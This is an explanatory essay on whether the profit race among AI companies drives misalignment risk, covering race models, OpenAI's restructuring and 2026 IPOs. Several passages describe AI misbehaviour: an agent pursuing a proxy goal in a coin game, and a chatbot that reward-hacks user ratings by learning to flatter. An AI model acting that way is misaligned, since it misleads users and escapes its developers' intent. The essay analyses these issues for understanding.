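# The profit race between AI companies as a cause of misalignment risk

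## The two concerns and the argument that joins them

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Critics of these companies tend to have one of two worries. Some fear the power that a handful of firms are gaining over markets, politics and people's lives. Others, many of them AI safety researchers, fear the systems themselves, since a machine that pursues goals nobody intended could do serious harm. The bridging argument, which joins the two worries, is that corporate incentives cause the technical danger, because competition for profit pushes companies to cut safety work and release systems before anyone knows how to make them behave as intended.

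### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals, or shows behaviour, that its developers did not intend. (A developer is any organisation that trains advanced models, whether a company, a nonprofit or a state project.) *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an agent, a program that acts on its own, to collect a coin in a game. The coin stayed in the same place throughout training. When the researchers then moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach that place instead of collecting the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so even a perfect score would not have revealed the problem.

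Such a mistake is harmless in a game. Misalignment risk is the chance that misaligned systems cause serious harm. It depends on how often these mistakes arise in important systems and on whether someone catches them before they do damage.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more loosely, so that a system can also be misaligned with its users, a particular community or society as a whole. Suppose a company deliberately builds a video feed that keeps teenagers awake at night. The feed does what its makers wanted but conflicts with what most of society wants, so in this looser sense corporate greed has caused misalignment more or less by definition. In the narrow sense, the bridging argument claims that the pursuit of profit leaves companies with systems they did not intend, which is a bolder claim and easier to get wrong.

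### Corporate power and market power

Economists say a company has market power when it faces little competition and can therefore set prices or terms. Corporate power is the broader ability to shape markets, politics and people's lives without effective checks, and critics of the AI industry are usually concerned with this broader power. "It's not just market power we need to be concerned with," the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry, wrote in *Artificial Power* (2025), before discussing government, the redesign of work and the energy supply.

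The choice of sense matters because racing requires a rival. In this debate, to race is to give up safety for speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead. A monopolist has as much market power as a company can have, but no one to race against. Anyone who fears market power alone is therefore complaining of too little competition, while the bridging argument blames competition for the danger. This conflict largely disappears if the concern is corporate power. The AI Now Institute counts six main players (Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic), and six firms can compete fiercely while no regulator, court or electorate restrains any of them. The bridging argument needs both rivals close enough to fear and outside checks too weak to slow anyone down.

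### Why the two camps have argued past each other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its footnotes cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter served its backers' priorities, and that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege some people did not have. She and her co-authors then published a response through the Distributed AI Research Institute, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. Their list of harms, quoted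 in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, included the concentration of power in a few hands. On this view, talk of machines with their own goals can sound like an excuse for the companies.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how each side criticizes the other. Researchers in AI ethics, the field closest to the critics of corporate power, make the "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms people are suffering now. Safety researchers respond with the "scoping argument" that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. These arguments reflect a disagreement about what alignment is for. Safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, while ethics researchers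 ask whose values an AI system should have.

The two groups also seldom work together or discuss each other's field. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, put 95.4% of 3,555 papers in a category they call disengagement. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and an author writing about bias in lending has no particular duty to discuss deceptive machines. The two camps also don't include everyone in the field, as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023) warns. Many people share both concerns or have different ones.

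The suspicion has continued since the letter, and when company heads began calling for a slower pace in 2026, some commentators thought it was a scheme. The blogger Scott Alexander lists their theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): talk of extinction advertises the product's power, displaces news about plagiarism and water use, or helps bring about regulation that only a few well-connected firms can survive. He replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that some of the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

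There has also been some convergence. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics of the company issued a public statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They wrote in its opening sentence that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control, yet races to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The opening sentence mentions both fears and the race, but one can agree with it without believing that the race is what makes the technology escape control, a claim that needs its own argument.

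### The argument in five steps

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the fullest version, and did so from inside the industry: all three were then at OpenAI. Their subject is responsible development in general, which takes in security and social effects as well as safety. Applied to misalignment, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Being first pays.
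2. Speed and safety draw on the same staff, time and computing power.
3. Each company therefore trims safety.
4. As a result, companies build or release misaligned systems.
5. Much of the harm falls on outsiders.

Step 1 is open to question. An early leader can make it hard for customers to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and talent while others are still catching up. But latecomers also have advantages, since they learn from the leader's research without paying for it and know more about what buyers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues therefore treat a first-mover advantage as an assumption, and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. Their argument applies equally to a race with no finishing line, in which companies compete perpetually to stay ahead, provided that several are close together and none has an entrenched lead.

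Safety work costs money for testing, careful data selection and research into making a system reliable. It can also delay a company by months or lead it to decide against building a lucrative product. Step 2 can be true even if safety work contributes to speed, as long as the same engineer, or the same computer time, would contribute more if the company used them for something else.

If one company moves faster by testing less, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to test less too. Armstrong and colleagues described a dynamic of this kind in a mathematical race model in 2013. Once all the companies have cut back, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their systems are riskier. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than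 if they had cooperated. Good intentions are a poor defence against it, because even a company whose managers sincerely want safer systems gives up its place if it slows down alone, and it may not slow anyone else.

A collective-action problem among companies does not necessarily hurt the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, which companies want to escape but which benefit shoppers. A race on safety is different because of step 5 and externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those whose decisions cause them. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as its buyer. For AI, Askell and colleagues imagine a system with a faulty training goal operating in a critical setting, where most of the victims would be neither the developer nor its customers. The damage could exceed what the developer or its insurer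 could pay, and future generations cannot sue.

Externalities and collective-action problems need different remedies, though they are easily confused. An agreement among the companies to slow down would solve the collective-action problem but not the externality, because the companies would still choose the amount of safety that suited them, which might be too little for everyone else.

### Two routes to a misaligned system

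Step 4 covers two different mechanisms, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

On the less-checking route, the misalignment would have arisen anyway, and racing means that nobody notices or repairs it. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing leaves less time for alignment research and safety testing, so systems with the wrong goals are more likely to reach the public. In the coin game, a team days from launch is probably less likely to try moving the coin than a team with a month to spare.

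The worse-training route starts earlier. Here commercial goals shape what developers train a model to do, and so create the misalignment. Training works by scoring a model's outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, and the score often captures only part of what the developers want, as Bengio and colleagues explain. That gap leaves room for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. Now imagine a company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, because satisfied users renew their subscriptions. The company wants a helpful assistant. Flattery earns good ratings as well, and the chatbot learns to flatter. Nobody skipped a test. The trouble began with the choice of what to measure, and the company chose it because it tracks revenue. (Had the company wanted flattery all along, the chatbot would be doing as intended,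 and the complaint would be about corporate power and not about misalignment in the narrow sense.)

The natural remedy for less checking is more time and more testing. These may do little about a badly chosen score, which a company with no competitors could also adopt because it too wants customers to renew. Competition may make such a score more tempting, but the temptation comes from profit. So the worse-training route can happen without steps 1 to 3, while the less-checking route depends on them.

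### What "one problem" could mean

The bridging argument, even if sound, does not show that corporate power and misalignment are one problem, because "one problem" can mean at least three things.

Misalignment and the concentration of power could both result from the profit race, which would enrich and entrench a few firms while making them less cautious. Grey and Segerie come close to this view. They list the two risks separately but treat racing as making both more likely and more severe.

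The claim that the two concerns are the same harm is the hardest link between them to defend. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would not be misaligned in the narrow sense, yet it would make a company with few checks on it even more powerful. In defense of the claim, one might argue that people lose their say over decisions that govern their lives in either case, and that it hardly matters whether they lose it to a company's leaders or to a machine.

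The two concerns could also have the same remedy, so that a measure against one would reduce the other, but even a shared cause does not guarantee this. Breaking up a giant firm might weaken its political influence but add another competitor to the race. A limit on the speed of development or a safety duty that binds every developer at once might ease the race but leave the firms just as powerful.

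Four positions on the argument differ over which of its five steps they accept. People who think that profit makes the two concerns one problem, as the journalist Garrison Lovely has argued in an essay, accept all five. Those who blame rivalry rather than profit object to the word "pays" in step 1. They say nonprofits and governments would race as well, because being first brings prestige, military strength and the chance to set the terms for everyone else.

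The argument fails at step 4 for anyone who believes that alignment would be unsolved even without a race. They can accept that companies cut back on safety but deny that this explains much, because a slow and careful developer would not know how to build an aligned system either. This answers the worse-training route, but only partly answers the less-checking route, which already assumes that misalignment arises anyway. To reject that route, they also have to argue that extra time and testing would not have caught the fault or led to a cure.

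Those who expect markets to reward alignment reject steps 2 and 3. They argue that a system that does not do what people want is a bad product, so alignment work is part of building a good one, and a company that cuts back on it will lose sales. Askell and colleagues accept a version of this argument, in which buyers will pay more for safety if they can tell safe products from unsafe ones. Step 5 is harder for those who trust the market to answer, because bystanders are not customers and cannot respond to a system's failures by taking their business elsewhere.

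## The view that profit makes them one problem

In January 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that profit connects worries about extinction from AI with worries about its existing harms. His essay, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, was a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. He had spent five months interviewing or writing to three dozen people, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Joy Buolamwini, who studies how AI systems discriminate. In his summary, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he writes that the bitter debate between the two camps distracts from a more important conflict between people who want AI to earn more money and people who want to make it more human. The Jacobin essay sets trillion-dollar companies against civil society groups and sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity."

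Lovely starts with the puzzle of why many of the people building advanced AI continue even though they think it could end in disaster. He cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. A few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

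Lovely explains this by the size of the potential profit. The leading companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. He writes that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would draw no wage and could not join a union. If a model could do most of an employee's daily tasks for a few dollars, each copy would earn far more than it cost to run, and its owner would want millions of copies.

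The profit at stake would also make a dangerous system hard to shut down. Lovely argues that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging it, a common answer to fears about AI, might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. So besides missing faults because it is in a hurry, a company may find a fault and keep the system running because a fortune is at stake.

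Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) puts work at the centre of the argument. It says AGI is better understood as a machine that produces labour than as a new kind of mind, and notes that OpenAI itself defines the term as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Lovely calls the effort to build it the "Obsoleting Project" and describes it as an "inequality engine" that uses capital to put other people out of work for the benefit of shareholders. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, notes that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy, and that the issue cuts across the usual alliances, with Elon Musk siding with a trade union against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen.

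Mass unemployment of this kind would be a harm of corporate power, not misalignment in the narrow sense. But the goal of replacing workers bears on misalignment because it gives companies a reason to build systems that act alone. A program that drafts a letter for someone to check can do only limited damage. To replace that person, the program has to work for long stretches without supervision, use passwords and perhaps spend money, so a hidden fault could do more harm. The pursuit of profit could therefore raise misalignment risk even if no company skipped any tests.

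### The corporation as a misaligned machine

Other writers have gone further and compared the corporation itself to a misaligned machine. Musk had warned about an AI that is built to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself and its harvest until strawberry fields cover the whole planet. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) replied that technology start-ups behave this way, since they pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors. He wrote that the billionaires who feared such a machine had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image."

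In Chiang's account, the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing. The people inside a company have this ability, but the market rewards them for setting it aside and letting sales decide what is good. He therefore wanted corporations to "wake up" to the consequences of their behaviour, and thought this more urgent than whether computers would wake up.

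Comparing capitalism to a misaligned superintelligence gives no good reason to stop worrying about AI. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander notes that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. A fear can also be correct whatever its psychological origin. When Lovely's friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, he finds this "not exactly reassuring", because people already struggle to restrain the powerful optimisers they have.

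Tim O'Reilly, who founded a technology publishing company, draws lessons about oversight from the comparison. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), he borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs" and writes that society has given these machines an overriding command to increase profits and shareholder value. One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings to doctors.

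O'Reilly's most useful point is about why having people in charge of companies so often fails to help. Boards pay executives, directors and key employees partly in stock options, which gain value as the share price rises. The overseers therefore have "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern." Applied to AI, this would help explain why managers who sincerely worry about their systems still trim safety work (step 3 of the bridging argument). Slowing down would lose them money as well as their place in the race.

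O'Reilly also claims that AI systems will "inherit" the objectives of the corporations that own them. But a model that inherited the goal of profit intact would be aligned with its developer, even if the public fared badly. Misalignment in the narrow sense requires the model to inherit the goal imperfectly, as with the chatbot that learned to flatter. O'Reilly offers no evidence that this happens. The analogy with corporations is not evidence either, because a model acquires its habits through training, not through the contracts, pay and law that a company uses to pursue profit.

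He proposes treating profit as something a business needs to keep going, like petrol on a road trip, and building several goals into both companies and models from the start. He also wants governments to require registration and regular audits of powerful models. If he is right that the overriding command is the problem, a company with a different command should behave differently. OpenAI's founders tried to set up such an organisation.

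### OpenAI's path from charity to shareholders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said they would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its funders were donors and had no claim on any money it made.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could now earn a limited return, up to 100 times their money in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than it could raise as a charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

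Later investors wanted the cap removed. In October 2024 a group of them invested $6.6 billion, reportedly on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led a $40 billion round in 2025, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter to staff, writing that the cap had made sense when it seemed that a single AGI effort might dominate, but did not in a world with many strong AGI companies.

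OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation. Investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Under an earlier plan, the nonprofit would also have given up control, but OpenAI abandoned that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation still appoints the company's directors.

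The directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the bystanders in step 5 cannot.

People who blame profit cite this history as their main evidence. The founders saw the danger of commercial pressure and designed an organisation to resist it. Whenever they needed much more money, they gave investors a larger claim, until the claim had no limit. People who hold this view doubt that others would resist the pressure if founders with those intentions and that starting point could not.

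There are two reasons to be cautious about treating the removal of OpenAI's profit cap as evidence for this view. First, the cap was so high that it may have restrained very little. An investor who hopes to make ten times her money will press for the same things whether returns are capped at 100 times or not at all. Second, removing the cap matters mainly if OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history, and in that case it affects who gets the wealth, which is a question of corporate power. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully anyone tested a model in 2025.

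The race also began before OpenAI had investors. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in an email to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public through their legal dispute. OpenAI came to need capital because computing was expensive and it had rivals, and it turned to profit as a way to raise that capital. This history is good evidence that racing draws an organisation towards profit, but weaker evidence that profit started the race.

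### The financial pressure of 2026

The sums have since grown so large that they may themselves create pressure. Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the end of the first day, investors valued it at about $1.3 trillion. The company had warned them in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

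OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026), but has since postponed it. In June, Quartz (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Altman's advisers had offered him a choice between listing quickly at a lower price and waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion, and that he would not accept less than $1 trillion. In September, Altman gave safety and alignment work as the reason for the delay, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). Both explanations could be true. If safety was the deciding reason, OpenAI passed up a great deal of money for it, which people who blame profit would not have predicted. But the company could delay its listing without delaying its models, and keep racing with money from private investors.

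A stock market listing doesn't necessarily increase the pressure to hurry. It lets shareholders judge the company daily through its share price, but it also brings in cash and forces the company to disclose its risks. Fixed commitments are probably more dangerous. OpenAI has about $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), which notes that the obligations are fixed while the revenue is not. PitchBook considers the mismatch manageable as long as growth accelerates and "existential when it does not." A company in that position has a reason beyond greed to keep releasing products, because it might not survive a long pause.

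*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs report, puts industry-wide spending on chips, data centres and power at about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. That total covers six calendar years, while market commentators tend to quote $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five. Lee and Greenbaum describe their figure as a scenario, not a forecast. They based it on Wall Street's expectations for the chipmaker Nvidia's sales and did not try to estimate how much anyone will pay for AI. Spending has kept climbing. In November, Goldman Sachs estimated that worldwide AI investment would reach $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

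Most of the $7.6 trillion would go on chips, which lose value much faster than buildings do. In Lee and Greenbaum's example, a chip that costs $50,000 and lasts five years costs its owner $10,000 a year, and it may become uneconomic sooner if a much better one appears. They calculate that owners across the industry would write off about $2.2 trillion by 2031 if chips last seven years and about $4 trillion if they last three. If a company holds back a new model for six months to study a fault, its chips go on losing value, but it can still use them to serve older models. The cost of the delay therefore depends on how many customers leave for a rival in those six months.

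### Recklessness without capitalism

When Lovely shared his essay online, a reader who liked it objected that none of this is unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It was also no more careful. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and in 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded. The reader added that in China today, the state sets many of the priorities for AI and directs or supplies part of the investment, for reasons that have more to do with security and national strength than with free markets.

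Lovely conceded part of this. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to him in an interview, saying that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely said he had tried to describe the world as it is, without claiming much about what would happen under another system. But he thought it significant that the leading laboratories are all corporations. A company that automates its work cuts its costs and keeps the gain. A government may want growth and military advantage, but it must weigh these against stability and popular support, which mass unemployment would threaten. He also expected governments to spend more on preventing a catastrophe, because the victims would be their own citizens, while a company can leave the rest of society to bear the harm.

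Chernobyl counts against that last argument. The Soviet state owned the reactor and governed most of the people it endangered, so it could not treat the harm as somebody else's. It still ran a type of reactor whose designers knew of a serious flaw in the control rods. No free press, independent court or electorate could force it to fix the flaw. This suggests that power without outside checks is dangerous whoever holds it. That supports the critics of corporate power better than the critics of capitalism.

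Another participant in the discussion partly supported Lovely, despite thinking well of capitalism, by arguing that it should advance AI faster than other systems. Planners could in theory devote a fifth of the economy to computers, but they would gain little from it personally, whereas private owners who expect huge returns will readily make such an investment. Spending figures are consistent with this. The Apollo programme cost roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars over more than a decade, and AI investment is now several times that in a single year. The reader who had raised the Soviet examples agreed that capitalism probably does speed things up, but thought the difference too small for the economic system to be the main way of looking at the problem. Neither of them had measured the difference, and we can't observe how AI would have developed under planners.

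### One cause or the root cause

Much of this dispute comes from confusing a modest claim with an ambitious one. The modest claim is that profit is one cause of misalignment risk, meaning that a weaker profit motive would lower the risk if everything else stayed the same. The Soviet examples don't count against that claim, because profit can be one cause of the risk even if there are others.

Profit is one cause only if the hope of returns makes developers move faster than they otherwise would, build more autonomous systems, or train them on worse measures, and if these changes leave more dangerous faults in systems that people use. The scale of investment and OpenAI's search for capital make the effect on speed very plausible. The essays by Lovely, Chiang and O'Reilly don't settle whether the speed has led to worse testing or training, which would have to be established from company records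 and experiments.

If profit is the root cause, the other motives for racing either come from it or would be too weak to do much harm alone. Removing the profit motive would then remove most of the risk, but only if developers who weren't rushed could achieve alignment. Otherwise, they would still build misaligned systems for reasons unrelated to money.

The Soviet weapons programmes and OpenAI's early rivalry with Google both count against the claim that profit is the root cause. A defender might answer that even state rivalry comes from the pursuit of profit, since governments became interested in an AI race largely because companies built the technology and then lobbied for support by warning about China. That may be partly true of how the race began. But the race would not necessarily end if the profits did, because a government that sees AI as a source of military strength has its own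 reason to continue.

"Capitalism versus humanity" therefore claims more than Lovely's evidence supports. One of his readers proposed "unfettered capitalism versus humanity" instead, arguing that capitalism is a good servant but a bad master. That version drops the root-cause claim and keeps the modest one. It also shifts the blame from the existence of profit to the lack of anyone able to overrule the profit motive, and leaves open whether laws could make the pursuit of profit safe enough without ending it.

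## The view that rivalry, not profit, is the cause

People who blame rivalry agree with Lovely that the race makes AI systems more dangerous, but they think any valuable prize could start such a race. The prize could be money, prestige, military advantage or the chance to keep a powerful technology away from someone worse.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was not pursuing profit. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the US government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists found the danger improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first explosion. The government went ahead partly because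 it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this kind of race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which determines how fast it could go with no precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

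Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5. It scores 0.4 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.5. The less able team wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

How far teams will go depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

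Now take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability Δ and the enmity *e*.

1. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. If it does, it wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
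4. Staying behind is therefore at least as good when (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader sets its safety level as high as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the follower sets its safety at (1 − *e*) times the leader's. This puts the two teams level, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

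With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions and there is no disaster.

The leader can't simply be more careful, because the follower would then overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 when the enmity is 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of nearly 0.3, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. They don't reach this outcome because the follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8.

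### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. The danger also depends on what the teams know about one another. The chances of disaster below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when the enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
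|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a strong leader will also take risks if it sees a rival close behind.

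As an exception to the rule about extra teams, adding teams lowers the risk if capability matters far more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With capabilities spread between 0 and 10, for instance, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%. It is harder to say whether a market with fewer AI companies would be safer, since mergers change more than the number of teams.

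The finding on information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a small advantage improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Teams then have less to gain from neglecting safety. The race is also safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they keep them secret, unless even a small advantage greatly improves a team's odds.

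Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of dangerous secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the false estimate, but the estimate can explain only the beginning, because the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

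Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies whose newest systems stay hidden until they are deployed. The longer a system stays hidden, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival notices and responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement. Keeping rivals ignorant, which seems to follow from the 2013 model, could therefore backfire if the aim is an agreement to slow down.

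### Where profit would enter the model

The results of Armstrong and colleagues' model depend only on the number of teams, their capabilities, their enmity and what they know. Profit is not a variable, so the teams could be companies, universities or armies.

The same is true of the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which is applied to "businesses, nations and regions" competing for an unspecified prize. Developers who skip safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. If skipping safety makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, developers as a group do better by being careful once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but most will still be careless until it exceeds 78%. If the prize is far off, careful developers tend to do better, because the gains they collect along the way matter more than the prize. This suggests that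 a huge final payoff discourages caution, while ordinary earnings can encourage it because a careless company might lose them.

These models show that a race can start without profit, but profit may still matter in the race now under way, because the models don't specify why a team minds losing. Enmity is what a team would lose if a rival won, divided by what it would lose in a disaster. The numerator might mostly reflect money for a company and fear of a foreign army for a defence ministry.

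Bova and colleagues treat the prize as profit and ask what would happen if companies promised to share it. Under a windfall clause, the winner would donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner pledged half, and every company valued the donations as highly as its own success, losing would be half as bad for them. The enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 would double its safety to 0.4. The benefit would be smaller if the companies cared less about the causes.

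The calculation works only if the prize can be divided. Money is easy to divide, and market share can be partly shared, but military supremacy and the prestige of being first are much harder to share. A donation to charity would also do little to reassure a founder who thinks a rival can't be trusted with the technology. Taxing or sharing profit should therefore make developers more careful if profit causes most of the enmity between them, but they will race much as before if other motives cause most of it.

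### Companies and armies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors treat corporate and military races as two forms of the same collective-action problem. They imagine military leaders who think they have a 10% chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons if they build them, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10% risk.

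The choice between holding back and going ahead can depend on enmity, meaning how bad leaders think defeat is compared with losing control of the weapons. If holding back brings a 99% chance of defeat and going ahead brings a 10% chance of losing control, going ahead looks like the obvious choice to leaders who think the two outcomes are equally bad. But at the same odds, holding back is better if they think defeat is less than about a tenth as bad as losing control. This is true even though holding back almost certainly means defeat, and even if going ahead would guarantee victory.

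Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Boeing, which rushed out an updated 737 to compete with Airbus. Boeing added a flight-control system without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. They also cite the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. Ford calculated that a fix would cost $11 per car and sold the car without it. Boeing is the better example of racing, because it was trying to keep up with a rival. Ford was competing too, but a monopolist would have saved the same $11, so the Pinto supports the view that profit is the cause at least as well as the view that rivalry is.

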